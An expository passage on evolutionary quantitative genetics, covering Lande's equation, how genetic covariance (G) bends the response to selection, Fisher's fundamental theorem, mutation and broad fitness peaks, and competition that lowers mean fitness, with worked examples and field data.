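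Such a population will also converge on the peak if no other flat points lie nearby, the eigenvalue stays below 2/L by a fixed margin, and genetic variance does not run out too quickly in any direction. A population can still converge if the margin shrinks towards zero. In one of Ridenhour's examples, the variance of one trait falls as the inverse square of the number of generations, and its mean stops halfway to the optimum. In another, G is so large that a population near the higher of two peaks crosses the valley in a single generation and settles on the lower one. Ridenhour also published computer-checked proofs of the main theorems.

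These theorems allow any G to be paired with any surface. In Lande's equation the two are related, because log mean fitness is a smoothed version of individual fitness, P determines the amount of smoothing, and G is part of P. This relation limits the surface's curvature.

For one normally distributed trait, the slope of ln W̄ is S/P, or (z̄* − z̄)/P, where z̄* is the mean after selection. Now move the whole bell curve up slightly, keeping its variance and the fitness function fixed. By the same calculation that gave Lande's equation, z̄* rises P*/P times as fast as z̄, where P* is the variance after selection. The curvature of log mean fitness is therefore

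d² ln W̄/dz̄² = (P* − P)/P²

A variance cannot be negative, so the curvature cannot be lower than −1/P. It would reach that limit only if selection removed every trait value except one.

In Ridenhour's example, a is then at most 1/P, so Ga is at most G/P, which is the heritability. Since heritability cannot exceed 1, the mean cannot overshoot. This also holds far from the peak. Raising z̄ slightly never lowers the next generation's mean, so a population cannot overtake an otherwise identical one with a higher mean. A population at the peak stays there, so one that starts below the peak cannot pass it. For the same reason, a population cannot cross the bottom of a valley in log mean fitness.

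With several traits, the downward curvature cannot exceed P⁻¹ in any direction. G is also no larger than P in any direction, because the environmental part of P is a covariance matrix. Together, these limits mean that a population near a peak approaches it without oscillating. Ridenhour proves this for bell-shaped fitness and infers that overshooting would need a more sharply curved surface. If the traits are normally distributed, the limit on curvature rules out such a surface for any fitness function.

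The 2/L condition can fail even when no trait is in danger of overshooting, because it compares the largest genetic variance with the sharpest curvature, and these may belong to different traits. Suppose one trait has a genetic variance of 5 and is under almost no selection, while another has a genetic variance of 0.05 and a curvature of 5. The condition fails because 2/L is 0.4, far below the largest variance of 5. Yet genetic variance times curvature is only 0.25 for the second trait and close to zero for the first.

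The local approximation G∇m(z̄) can falsely predict that the mean overshoots a fitness peak. Near a bell-shaped peak, the slope of log fitness at the mean is the distance to the peak divided by ω², whatever the value of P. With P = 1, G = 0.5 and ω² = 0.2, the approximation predicts a step 2.5 times the distance to the peak, and the predicted mean would swing further away each generation. Lande's equation divides by ω² + P instead, and predicts that the mean covers 42% of the distance. A real overshoot would need something outside this model's assumptions, such as strongly non-normal traits, an optimum that moves between generations, or fitness that depends on what other individuals are like.

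### Selection in wild populations

The size of these errors depends on how strong and how curved selection is. Lande and Arnold's 1983 method prompted what Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, calls a "cottage industry" of field studies. *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 of these studies. *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations* (Kingsolver and Diamond, 2011) combined that collection with a later one, for a total of 4,651 estimates from 143 studies.

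Both collections measure traits in standard deviations, so P = 1, and a β of 0.15 means that one extra standard deviation raises fitness by 15% of the mean. The studies also estimate γ, the average curvature of relative fitness. Morrissey and Goudie's formulas give γ − β² as the curvature of log mean fitness, so for a single normal trait with quadratic log fitness, β divided by the slope at the mean is 1 + γ − β². The last two columns below apply this to Kingsolver and Diamond's medians, first with γ negative and then with γ positive.

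| Measure of fitness | Median size of β | Median size of γ | Ratio if fitness curves down | Ratio if fitness curves up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Mating success | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Fecundity | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Total fitness | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 1.05 |

For a typical trait, then, the slope of log fitness at the mean is within about 25% of the true selection gradient, and often much closer. Skew in the trait's distribution adds at most a similar error. For a strongly skewed trait, such as an exponentially distributed one, with log fitness linear in the trait, the fitted slope overstates the average slope by a fraction equal to the fitted slope. A fitted slope of 0.15, for example, is 15% higher than the average slope.

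The medians may be too high, because random error makes estimates look larger when we ignore their signs, and most studies did not report standard errors. They may also be too low, because many studies had reported values of γ that were wrong by a factor of 2, as Kingsolver and Diamond note. If the true median for total fitness is 0.24, the ratio for fitness that curves down falls from 0.81 to 0.69. Only 57 of the estimates of β and 18 of the estimates of γ used total fitness, which is the quantity in Lande's equation. Individual cases can also be far from the median, as with lifetime reproduction in the Soay sheep, where the ratio was 0.58.

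Estimates of γ are less reliable than estimates of β. Kingsolver and Diamond warn that γ can have the wrong sign when a population is more than one or two standard deviations from a peak. For most traits, the estimates of γ were spread evenly around zero, whereas they should usually be negative if most populations were close to their peaks. Body size was an exception, with 66% of estimates below zero, and some populations appeared to be within one or two standard deviations of the best size. Yet 70% of the estimates of β for size were positive, so selection favoured larger animals in most cases. Kingsolver and Diamond call this a puzzle, because if the peak moved at random, selection should favour smaller animals as often as larger ones.

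A more basic problem is that the fitted slopes may not measure the effect of the trait at all, because a good food supply can affect both the trait and fitness. Dobson, Pick and colleagues, in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, propose a test for studies that measure the same individuals repeatedly. If the trait itself affects fitness, regardless of what the neighbours are like, the slope should be the same whether the comparison is between individuals, between years or within one individual's life. If the slopes differ, something else is probably affecting both the trait and fitness, or fitness depends on how an animal compares with its neighbours. If fitness depends on that comparison, pooling data from several years pulls the estimate of β towards zero.

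A gradient measured in one year may not last. In the studies with repeated measurements that Kingsolver and Diamond analysed, selection changed direction between one measurement and the next about 25% of the time. Reversals were most common where selection was weak, so sampling error may account for many of them. Fluctuations cut the cumulative effect of selection by more than half in only 21% of the studies.

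## How genetic covariance constrains the ascent

In the breeder's equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, the genetic covariance matrix G can turn a population's evolution well away from the direction of the selection gradient, β. It can even make a trait evolve in the opposite direction to the selection on it. We can see why by treating G as defining a penalty on every possible change in the population's mean traits.

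### The price of a change

Let δ be any change in the mean traits. To first order, it raises log mean fitness by β·δ, which is each trait's change times its selection gradient, added up over the traits. Now subtract a price that depends on G:

β·δ − ½ δ·G⁻¹δ

The gradient of this expression with respect to δ is β − G⁻¹δ, which is zero only when δ = Gβ. This point is the maximum because the penalty, ½δᵀG⁻¹δ, grows at an increasing rate in every direction. The Breeder's Equation therefore predicts the change that maximises the gain in log mean fitness minus this penalty.

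For a single trait with genetic variance G, the penalty for a change of δ is δ²/2G, which is half the squared change measured in genetic standard deviations. The same change therefore carries a larger penalty when the trait has little genetic variance. With several traits, the penalty also depends on how the changes are combined. If the same genes raise two traits, the penalty is smaller for raising both together than for raising one while lowering the other.

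No animal incurs this penalty, and nothing weighs it against the gain. Multiplying β by any symmetric, positive definite matrix solves a problem of this form, so the result only helps us interpret G and is not evidence of a further optimisation missing from Lande's equation. Of all changes with the same penalty, the one in the direction of Gβ brings the largest gain, so it is the steepest path if we measure distance by the penalty. The natural gradient, a method in machine learning, corrects a gradient in a similar way.

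### Steepness depends on the units

The steepest direction gains the most height per unit of distance. On a map of bill length and bill depth, distance depends on the units along each axis. In the invented finch example, the gradient was (−0.1, 0.3) per millimetre, and a step proportional to it makes bills 1 mm shorter for every 3 mm deeper. If we measure length in centimetres and leave depth in millimetres, the gradient becomes (−1, 0.3), and a proportional step makes bills about 33 mm shorter for every 1 mm deeper, even though the birds and their fitness haven't changed.

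Multiplying β by G removes this dependence on units. With the invented gradient as β and the rough G matrix for the finches, bills are predicted to become 0.08 mm longer and 0.13 mm deeper in the next generation. Measuring length in centimetres divides its variance by 100 and its covariance with depth by 10, but the predicted changes stay the same.

The same problem affects comparisons between traits. Hansen and Houle (2008) point out in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters* that one trait's evolvability in centimetres can't be meaningfully compared with another's in grams. They usually divide each trait by its mean, so that changes are expressed as percentages.

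A locally equivalent utility, U, is still locally equivalent after a change of units, because rescaling a trait multiplies its slope in U and its slope in log fitness by the same factor. The definition doesn't involve G either, but G affects how fast the population climbs U. When β is close to the gradient of log fitness at the mean, one generation of selection changes U, to first order, by a positive multiple of β·Gβ. Because β·Gβ is the genetic variance of a combination of traits, it cannot be negative. To first order, G can therefore slow or stop the ascent of U but cannot reverse it.

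### Two correlated traits

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a genetic correlation of 0.9. Selection favours higher values of trait 1 and, half as strongly, lower values of trait 2:

G = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and β = (1, −0.5)

The response is

Δz̄₁ = 1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55

Δz̄₂ = 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.40

Trait 2 rises although selection opposes it. Animals with high values of trait 1 leave more offspring, and most of the genes that raise trait 1 also raise trait 2. This effect outweighs the direct selection against trait 2. A correlated response is a change in one trait caused by selection on another.

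| | Uncorrelated traits | Genetic correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trait 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Change in trait 2 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| First-order gain in log mean fitness, β·Gβ | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Angle between the response and β | 0° | 63° |

Selection in this example is much stronger than in most wild populations. If it were a tenth as strong, the changes would be a tenth as large and the gains a hundredth, but the angle and the ratio between the two gains would be the same. The angle depends on the units, however. Measuring trait 2 in units a tenth of the size would increase the angle from 63 to 85 degrees but leave the gain at 0.35.

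The eigenvectors of G show why some of the gain is lost. The genetic variance is 1.9 in the direction that raises both traits equally, but only 0.1 in the direction that raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2 by the same amount. Moving the population a given distance in the second direction therefore takes selection 19 times as strong as in the first. Here selection is only three times as strong in the second direction, so the population moves more than six times as far in the first.

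Hansen and Houle define evolvability as the distance a population moves in the direction of β, per unit of selection. In the example it is 0.28, and it would be 1 without the correlation. Their conditional evolvability applies when stabilising selection prevents the population from moving in any direction except β. It is 0.11, so the mean would change by only (0.11, −0.055).

Correlations can also help. If selection favoured higher values of both traits, with β = (1, 0.5), the correlation would raise the gain from 1.25 to 2.15.

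If G has genetic variance in every direction, the correlation only delays the population's arrival at a fitness peak. Suppose the peak is at (2, −1), the population starts at (0, 0), and β is 0.05 times the remaining distance, so that selection in the first generation is a tenth of that in the table. If G stays constant, trait 2 moves away from its optimum for 20 generations, reaching 0.29, and then falls. It is back at its starting value by about generation 80 and halfway to its optimum by about generation 220.

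### Directions without genetic variance

Johnstone, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model*, write the response to selection as a sum over the eigenvectors of G. Each term is the part of β that lies along one eigenvector, multiplied by the genetic variance in that direction. If the variance is zero, the term vanishes, and selection produces no change in that direction, however strong it is.

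Suppose the genetic correlation between the two traits is exactly 1. Animals can then combine a high trait 1 with a low trait 2 only because of environmental differences such as food or illness, so selection for that combination has no effect on the next generation. The selection gradients (1, −0.5), (0.5, 0) and (3, −2.5) all produce the same response, (0.5, 0.5). The change between generations is therefore not enough to tell them apart, which limits what can be learned about an agent's utility from evolutionary change. Measuring traits and fitness within a generation would distinguish them, because β = P⁻¹S and the environmental differences between animals keep the phenotypic covariance matrix, P, invertible.

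A population can therefore stop evolving before log mean fitness reaches its maximum. With a correlation of 1 and the peak still at (2, −1), the mean moves to (0.5, 0.5) and stays there, even though selection still favours a higher trait 1 and a lower trait 2.

Measuring the traits one at a time may not reveal such a constraint. For example, three traits could each have a genetic variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 with each of the others. If selection favours raising all three equally, each trait's response is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Ridenhour and Ridenhour credit the geneticist Dickerson with an early example of traits that have equal genetic variances but cannot evolve in some directions.

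Small eigenvalues have a similar effect in practice. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the remaining distance to the peak halves every 7 generations in the direction with a variance of 1.9, and every 138 generations in the direction with a variance of 0.1. If the smaller variance were 0.001, each halving would take nearly 14,000 generations. The environment may change before then, or the population may die out. Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues (2013) call the directions with little genetic variance the "nearly null space" in *Visualizing Genetic Constraints*. To set the cutoff, they recommend a model by Gomulkiewicz and Houle that combines evolution with changes in population size. It gives the variance below which a population in a changing environment effectively fails to adapt.

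The same reasoning applies to traits that are curves, such as body mass at every age. Chen, Pigoli and colleagues (2026) note in *A functional mixed-effects model for the joint analysis of amplitude and phase* that selection for a change in a growth curve has little or no effect if the change lies in a direction with almost no genetic variance.

### How much correlations slow wild populations

Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, studied ten populations of seven bird species, which field biologists had followed for more than 12 years. The traits were body mass and the lengths of the wing, bill and tarsus, a leg bone. The team estimated G from pedigrees and β from the number of young fledged each year. They then calculated the expected gain in fitness twice, once with the estimated G and once with all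 the genetic correlations set to zero.

The correlations reduced the expected gain by 28% on average, compared with 72% in the two-trait example. About 60% of the genetic variance lay along a single axis, overall body size, and selection acted almost at right angles to it.

Results differ in other organisms. *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations* reports that genetic covariances in ragweed speed up predicted adaptation by a factor of about 1.5, and by nearly 3 in a population from West Virginia. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* reports a relatively modest constraint in red deer. Teplitsky and colleagues also describe Agrawal and Stinchcombe's review of 45 plant and animal studies, which found no general tendency for genetic correlations to help or hinder adaptation.

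All of these figures compare one prediction with another. They show how G would affect the response to selection if the Breeder's Equation were right, but not whether the populations evolved as predicted.

### Lines of least resistance

Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, tested whether G could predict how species had diverged. If G slows evolution in some directions more than others, closely related species should differ mainly in the direction with the greatest genetic variance, which Schluter called g_max. This bias should fade with time as populations reach their fitness peaks.

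Schluter measured three-spined sticklebacks from 67 families, with wild parents from Enos Lake on Vancouver Island and offspring raised in the laboratory. The traits were body length, body depth, mouth width, and the number and length of the gill rakers, which strain food from the water. The direction of greatest genetic variance, g_max, accounted for 71% of the total. Along it, fish ranged from those with narrow mouths and many long gill rakers to those with wide mouths and few, short ones. The main direction of difference among stickleback populations was only 18 degrees from g_max, compared with an average of about 68 degrees for random directions.

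Schluter then added published data on Galápagos finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice. Across the five groups, the average angle from g_max was 35 degrees. Species that had diverged in directions far from g_max had also diverged less. The collared and pied flycatchers, for example, differed only a little, in a direction far from g_max. The alignment seemed to weaken with time, although the trend was not statistically significant. Schluter estimated that the bias lasts for at least four million years.

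Selection could also explain this pattern. In a lake, fish with narrow mouths and many gill rakers may do well on plankton, and fish with wide mouths and few rakers may do well on the bottom. Selection for these two combinations could create the genetic correlation and later split the population into two species that differ along the same axis of variation. G would then match the direction of evolution without having caused it. Schluter could not rule this out. The direction of greatest phenotypic variance also predicted divergence almost as well as g_max did, so the data give little reason to think that genetic variance in particular was responsible.

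Later studies used much larger samples. *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* (Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues, 2022) compared 40 G matrices with the differences among populations of the same plants. It found that 81% of populations had diverged in directions of above-average evolvability. Evolvability in the direction of divergence averaged 1.62 times the mean across all directions.

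Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, combined data on living populations and species with 589 fossil series from 150 lineages. They measured evolvability as a trait's genetic variance divided by the square of its mean. Because fossils have no pedigrees, they estimated genetic variance in the fossil series as 33% of phenotypic variance, a figure based on the living species.

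| What diverged | Extra divergence when evolvability doubles | Variation in divergence explained by evolvability |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of the same species | 38% | 30% |
| Different species | 28% | 12% |
| Samples within a fossil series | 34% | 37% |

Fossil samples come in a known order, so they can show whether evolvability predicts later change, which comparisons of living species can't. The evolvability of one sample predicted the size of the change to the next, although it explained only 17% of the variation. These results concern how far a trait moved, not whether it increased or decreased, so they don't test whether populations moved uphill in fitness.

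Holstad and colleagues reject Schluter's alternative explanation for their data. Stabilising selection would have to be at least 10,000 times stronger on some traits than on others to produce the pattern. If the explanation were right, they would also expect evolvability to predict differences between species at least as well as differences between populations, because selection takes time to shape G.

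### Why evolution is slower than G allows

If a shortage of genetic variance limited these populations, they should have needed most of the available time to change as much as they did. Holstad and colleagues calculate that a trait with moderate evolvability under moderate selection would take 29 generations to change by 5%, the median divergence in the fossil data. The median gap between fossil samples was 35,115 years. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* gives a similar calculation, in which a trait with typical evolvability doubles in size after 770 generations of steady selection of typical strength.

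Shorter studies have also predicted changes that did not occur, such as in birds' laying dates. Teplitsky and colleagues report that most studies using the single-trait version of the Breeder's Equation have found that predicted and observed evolution do not match. Predictions over one generation have been more accurate, and Schluter cites Peter and Rosemary Grant's work on Darwin's finches as a success. A prediction can fail even if G is right, because the estimate of β may be wrong or the environment may have changed. But it is strange that genetic variance predicts how far populations diverge, since populations seem to have far more of it than they need. Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2024) call this *The Paradox of Predictability* in the title of their review.

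Holstad and colleagues suggest that populations are chasing optima that move back and forth within a limited range. Let V be the variance of the optimum over time, a the rate at which it returns to its central value, and r the rate at which the population tracks it, which is proportional to evolvability. The variance of the population's log mean trait over time is then

D = Vr/(r + a)

If r = a/10, the optimum turns back before the population can follow it far, and D is only V/11. If r = 10a, the population keeps up and D is 10V/11. So when the optimum moves quickly, evolvability can affect how far populations diverge, even if they have plenty of time. The model fits the fossil data with optima that fluctuate over years or decades. However, swapping the values of r and a gives an equally good fit, so the data cannot show that the populations were too slow to keep up. The model also fails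 to explain the differences between fly wings, which have kept accumulating over millions of years.

Fly wing shape has diverged in the directions with the most genetic variance, but orders of magnitude more slowly than that variance would allow. Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes instead that selection on wing size explains both patterns. Cai simulated 20 populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations, using measured effects of mutations on wing size and 24 shape traits. Selection acted only on size, but the shape traits still diverged mainly in those directions, and strong selection on size slowed their divergence about a hundredfold. Many mutations affect both size and shape, so selection against changes in size also removed variation in shape.

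The simulations show that selection on size is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it did so in real flies. Cai's other evidence is that wing size has unusually little genetic variance given how much mutation supplies, as we would expect if selection acted mainly on size. If Cai is right, species can differ in two dozen traits in the directions that G predicts even though β is close to zero for all of those traits.

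### Estimating a matrix that changes

A G matrix for k traits contains k(k + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 15 for five traits and 210 for twenty. Each is hard to measure. Schluter's 67 families of sticklebacks gave a heritability of 0.04 for body depth, with a standard error of 0.18, so the true value could have been zero or about a third.

Sampling error also tends to make the largest eigenvalues of an estimated matrix too large and the smallest too small. Even if a population had the same genetic variance in every direction, a small sample would seem to show a line of least resistance and some directions with hardly any variance. Johnstone and colleagues note that the standard method, restricted maximum likelihood, usually becomes impractical beyond about 20 traits and can be badly biased for these features of G. A simpler method often estimates a negative variance for some combination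 of traits, in which case Gβ would predict evolution against the direction of selection. Their method assumes that the eigenvalues follow a curve with only a few parameters, and estimates those parameters instead.

Gaydos and colleagues also warn that directions with small eigenvalues may be just noise. They search the nearly null space for the simplest patterns, such as a smooth change in growth across all ages, and suggest taking a constraint seriously if biologists can make sense of the pattern.

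Leaving traits out causes the opposite error, in which a population can look freer to evolve than it is. In 25 G matrices from animals, Holstad and colleagues calculated how evolvable each trait would be if overall body size could not change. The median evolvability fell by 43%. Holding more traits constant might lower it further, but nobody can measure every trait that selection acts on.

Even a perfect estimate of G goes out of date, because selection, mutation, migration and chance all change the genetic variances and covariances. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance* argues that the covariance between flower number and a leaf trait in male white campions, *Silene latifolia*, could change within a few generations, using genetic variation the plants already have. A correlation that comes from separate genes inherited together can break down quickly, while one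 that comes from single genes affecting both traits is usually more stable. In the simulations in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity*, traits whose optima rose and fell together evolved stronger positive genetic covariances than traits whose optima moved independently.

Some features of G last much longer. *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* compared seven species of *Anolis* lizard separated by over 40 million years. Their G matrices had diverged substantially but still shared at least two main axes of variation, and the species differed mostly along the larger one. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* found similar patterns of variation in two families of flies that separated about 60 million years ago. An old estimate of G may therefore still show which direction has the most genetic variance,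 even when the individual variances and covariances have changed too much for it to predict the next generation's response.

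## When fitness rises, when it falls, and when nothing is being climbed

If an individual's fitness depends only on its own traits, selection raises log mean fitness. To first order, the gain per generation is β·Gβ, which cannot be negative because it is a genetic variance.

An animal with breeding values g has a predicted relative fitness of 1 + β·(g − z̄), and β·Gβ is the variance of these predictions across the population. If the traits include everything heritable that affects fitness, this variance is the additive genetic variance in relative fitness.

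If the traits are normally distributed with a constant P, the curvature of log mean fitness can cancel at most half of the first-order gain, β·Gβ, so log mean fitness rises in every generation where that gain is positive.

Arun, Angus-Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the additive genetic variance for relative fitness*, derive the same expression for genes. They replace the traits with the number of copies of each gene variant, and β with each variant's average effect on relative fitness. They also show that the variance can be calculated from changes in gene frequencies, without measuring the fitness of any individual. The equivalent formula for traits is

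β·Gβ = Δz̄·G⁻¹Δz̄

β·Gβ is the squared length of the population's step, measured in genetic standard deviations. When fitness depends on other individuals, β·Gβ still measures how far the population moves, but it may no longer measure a gain in mean fitness.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A population's mean fitness does not always increase at that rate, although for decades most biologists thought the theorem meant that it did. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, cite a 1964 model by Moran in which two linked genes affect fitness in combination and mean fitness can fall. Fisher himself argued that a species' average growth rate must stay close to zero, because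 otherwise the species would overrun the world or die out.

Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, worked out what Fisher had meant. Let p be the frequency of a gene variant and b its average effect on fitness. Mean fitness is the sum of bp over all the variants, so the change in mean fitness is exactly

ΔW̄ = Σ b Δp + Σ p′ Δb

where p′ is the frequency in the next generation. Fisher's theorem is about Σ b Δp, the change that comes from gene frequencies while each variant's effect stays the same. In discrete generations, this equals the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The other sum, Σ p′ Δb, covers everything that alters a variant's effect, such as weather, crowding, competitors and the other genes in the population. Fisher called all of this the environment. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the split in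 a few lines from the product rule of calculus.

*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) illustrates the split with a gene that has two variants. Individuals with two copies of the better variant have a fitness of 1.2, those with one copy 1.0 and those with none 0.9. The three groups initially make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. The table shows how mean fitness changes in one generation if individuals mate at random, and if they fertilise themselves.

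| Change in mean fitness | Random mating | Self-fertilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Due to selection | 0.0114 | 0.0114 |
| Due to how genes pair up in the offspring | −0.0041 | 0.0106 |
| Total | 0.0074 | 0.0220 |

The parents have the same numbers of offspring in both cases, so selection is equally strong. Grafen argues that the pairing effect can't be part of selection, because pairing would change average height in much the same way even if every individual had the same fitness.

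Price accepted the theorem but found it disappointing. Selection improves a population's fitness for the conditions that existed an instant earlier. Since those conditions keep changing, the improvements may not accumulate, and Price thought mean fitness "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". He wanted a theorem about fitness measured by a fixed standard.

Grafen replies that no such standard exists. A new competitor or disease changes which traits are useful, but selection depends only on current conditions, so a measure of its effect this year should leave out what fitness will depend on next year. Frank sees no resolution to the disagreement between biologists who find it misleading to isolate selection in this way and those who find it informative.

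Both sides of this disagreement accept that the theorem doesn't identify a quantity that evolution as a whole always increases, which matters more for the question of utility than the disagreement itself. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) treats Wright's landscape and Fisher's theorem as different kinds of theory. Wright's landscape models how populations change over time, as does Lande's equation.

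### Climbing without getting higher

A population can gain fitness through selection in every generation and still have the same mean fitness a thousand generations later. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) models a population following a fitness peak that moves at a constant speed.

Suppose the peak has a squared width of 20 and moves by 0.05 per unit of time, and the trait has a genetic variance of 0.5. The trait mean settles 2 units behind the peak. The selection gradient there is 2/20 = 0.1, so the mean moves at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, as fast as the peak. Selection raises mean log fitness at a rate of β·Gβ = 0.005, and the peak's movement lowers it at the same rate, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

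Grafen's full equation has three more terms. Crowding pushes the population's growth rate towards zero. Stabilising selection raises mean fitness by narrowing the spread of the trait, and mutation lowers it by widening the spread. The last two effects cancel once the genetic variance stops changing.

Engen and Sæther (2024) generalise this balance in work summarised by the American Society of Naturalists. Mutation, random changes in gene frequencies and environmental fluctuations keep lowering fitness and, in doing so, create the genetic variance on which selection acts. A population that appears to have stopped evolving can therefore still have plenty of genetic variance in fitness.

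### How much fitness selection adds in the wild

*Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) gives the most extensive estimates of additive genetic variance in relative fitness, based on pedigrees and lifetime numbers of offspring for 249,430 birds and mammals from 19 populations. The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.497, with a median of 0.10 and an average of 0.185, about twice the average of earlier estimates.

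These values are large compared with the effect of any one trait. A trait with a heritability of 0.3 and a selection gradient of 0.26, the median for total fitness in Kingsolver and Diamond's collection, contributes 0.3 × 0.26² ≈ 0.02. About five such traits, all uncorrelated, would add up to the median of 0.10.

With a variance of 0.10, selection alone would raise mean fitness by 10% per generation. Even if fitness rose for only one generation and then stayed at its new level, a previously stable population would grow 2.6-fold over the next ten generations. None of the 19 populations showed such exponential growth. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that mutation, immigration or a worsening environment must have cancelled the gains.

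Overestimates of the genetic variance would also explain the missing growth. The team checked for several causes of error, such as inbreeding and similarities between siblings due to their mother rather than their genes. But the estimates also depend on how researchers define fitness. Arun and colleagues describe two studies of largely the same red deer. One measured fitness as lifetime offspring and estimated a variance of 0.1, while the other measured it as each deer's contribution to population growth and estimated 0.64. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) found a genetic variance in lifetime fitness close to zero in common terns, with high uncertainty.

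In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of selection and environment experimentally. They planted seeds of known parentage from three wild populations of partridge pea, an annual legume, close to where each population grew. The next year, they planted the offspring of these plants alongside more seeds from the original crosses. Both groups grew in the same conditions that year, so the weather could not explain any difference between them.

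At one site in Minnesota, the plants produced an average of 1.40 seeds per seed planted in 2016. Weighting each family by its success raises the average to 1.75, so selection should have added 0.35. But 2017 was a worse year. Unselected seeds from the original crosses averaged 0.85, and the offspring of the 2016 plants averaged 0.94. That difference is smaller than the sampling error, and the offspring did much worse than their parents had.

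Selection raised fitness significantly in all but one cohort, but usually by considerably less than the theorem predicted. Changes in the environment usually affected fitness more than selection did, whether they raised it or lowered it. Families that did well in one year often did poorly in the next, so part of what selection had favoured was no longer an advantage.

### Mutation and broad peaks

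A population may not end up on the highest fitness peak even if the peaks never move. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews a standard model of biological evolution in which offspring differ from their parents by random mutations. Let the fitness peak be a bell curve with height f and width s, and let mutations have a standard deviation of σ in each of d dimensions. At equilibrium, the population multiplies each generation by

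λ = f × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s²

Now compare two peaks in one dimension, far enough apart that mutants rarely cross between them.

| | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness at the top | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Width, relative to the size of mutations | 1 | 10 |
| Growth per generation at equilibrium | 1.24 | 1.43 |

The fittest possible individual is at the top of the narrow peak, but mutation soon moves most of its descendants onto the slopes. Lineages on the broad peak lose much less fitness to mutation, so they grow faster and take over. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments on viruses that confirmed it.

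Mutation can also make mean fitness fall. If every individual started at the top of the narrow peak, mean fitness would drop from 2.0 to 1.41 in one generation and then approach 1.24. The loss is greater when mutations affect many dimensions. In ten dimensions, even a peak ten times as wide as the mutations keeps only 61% of its height.

At equilibrium, a population's growth rate equals its mean fitness, so the broad peak wins because its population has the higher mean. A utility function equal to the fitness of a single individual would rank the two peaks in the opposite order. It would match the direction of selection on either peak but wrongly predict which one lineages end up occupying.

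### Competition that lowers mean fitness

Frequency-dependent selection can lower mean fitness without any mutation or change in the weather. Suppose fitness is

W(z) = exp(0.1z − 0.3z̄)

where z could be how aggressively an animal competes for food. An animal does better if it is more aggressive, but an equal increase in the average aggressiveness of the population costs it three times as much. In a large population, one animal has almost no effect on the average, so the selection gradient is 0.1. With G = 1, the mean rises by 0.1 per generation.

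With a constant P, log mean fitness is −0.2z̄ plus a constant, so it falls by 0.02 per generation. Fisher's split shows where the loss comes from:

- Selection adds β·Gβ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- The increase in everyone else's aggressiveness takes away 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

After 50 generations, the mean trait has risen by 5 and mean fitness has fallen to 37% of its initial value. A less aggressive animal would still have fewer offspring than its neighbours. A locally equivalent utility increases with z because it follows how an animal's own trait affects its fitness while the rest of the population stays the same.

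Frank and Slatkin describe a milder case, based on a model by Cooke and colleagues of birds competing for territory. Field studies often find that birds with larger clutches have higher fitness and that clutch size is heritable, but average clutch size doesn't increase. In the model, the number of eggs depends on the size of a bird's territory, and more aggressive birds get larger shares of a fixed area. Selection makes the population more aggressive, but tougher competition exactly cancels the gain, so the average territory and the average clutch stay the same size.

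*Phenotypic and genetic integration of personality and growth under competition*, a paper on the sheepshead swordtail (a freshwater fish), describes the same effect for traits that depend on access to resources. Selection on these traits tends to make an animal's rivals more competitive, which offsets the expected change. According to the review *Natural and human‐induced environmental changes and their effects on adaptive potential*, the effects of other individuals' genes can even reverse a population's response to selection.

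With only one trait, the population is always climbing some function, provided that β depends only on the current mean. To find the function, we add up β along the trait axis:

V(z̄) = ∫ β dz̄

V is defined so that its slope is β. In the example, V is 0.1z̄, which rises by 0.01 per generation while log mean fitness falls by 0.02.

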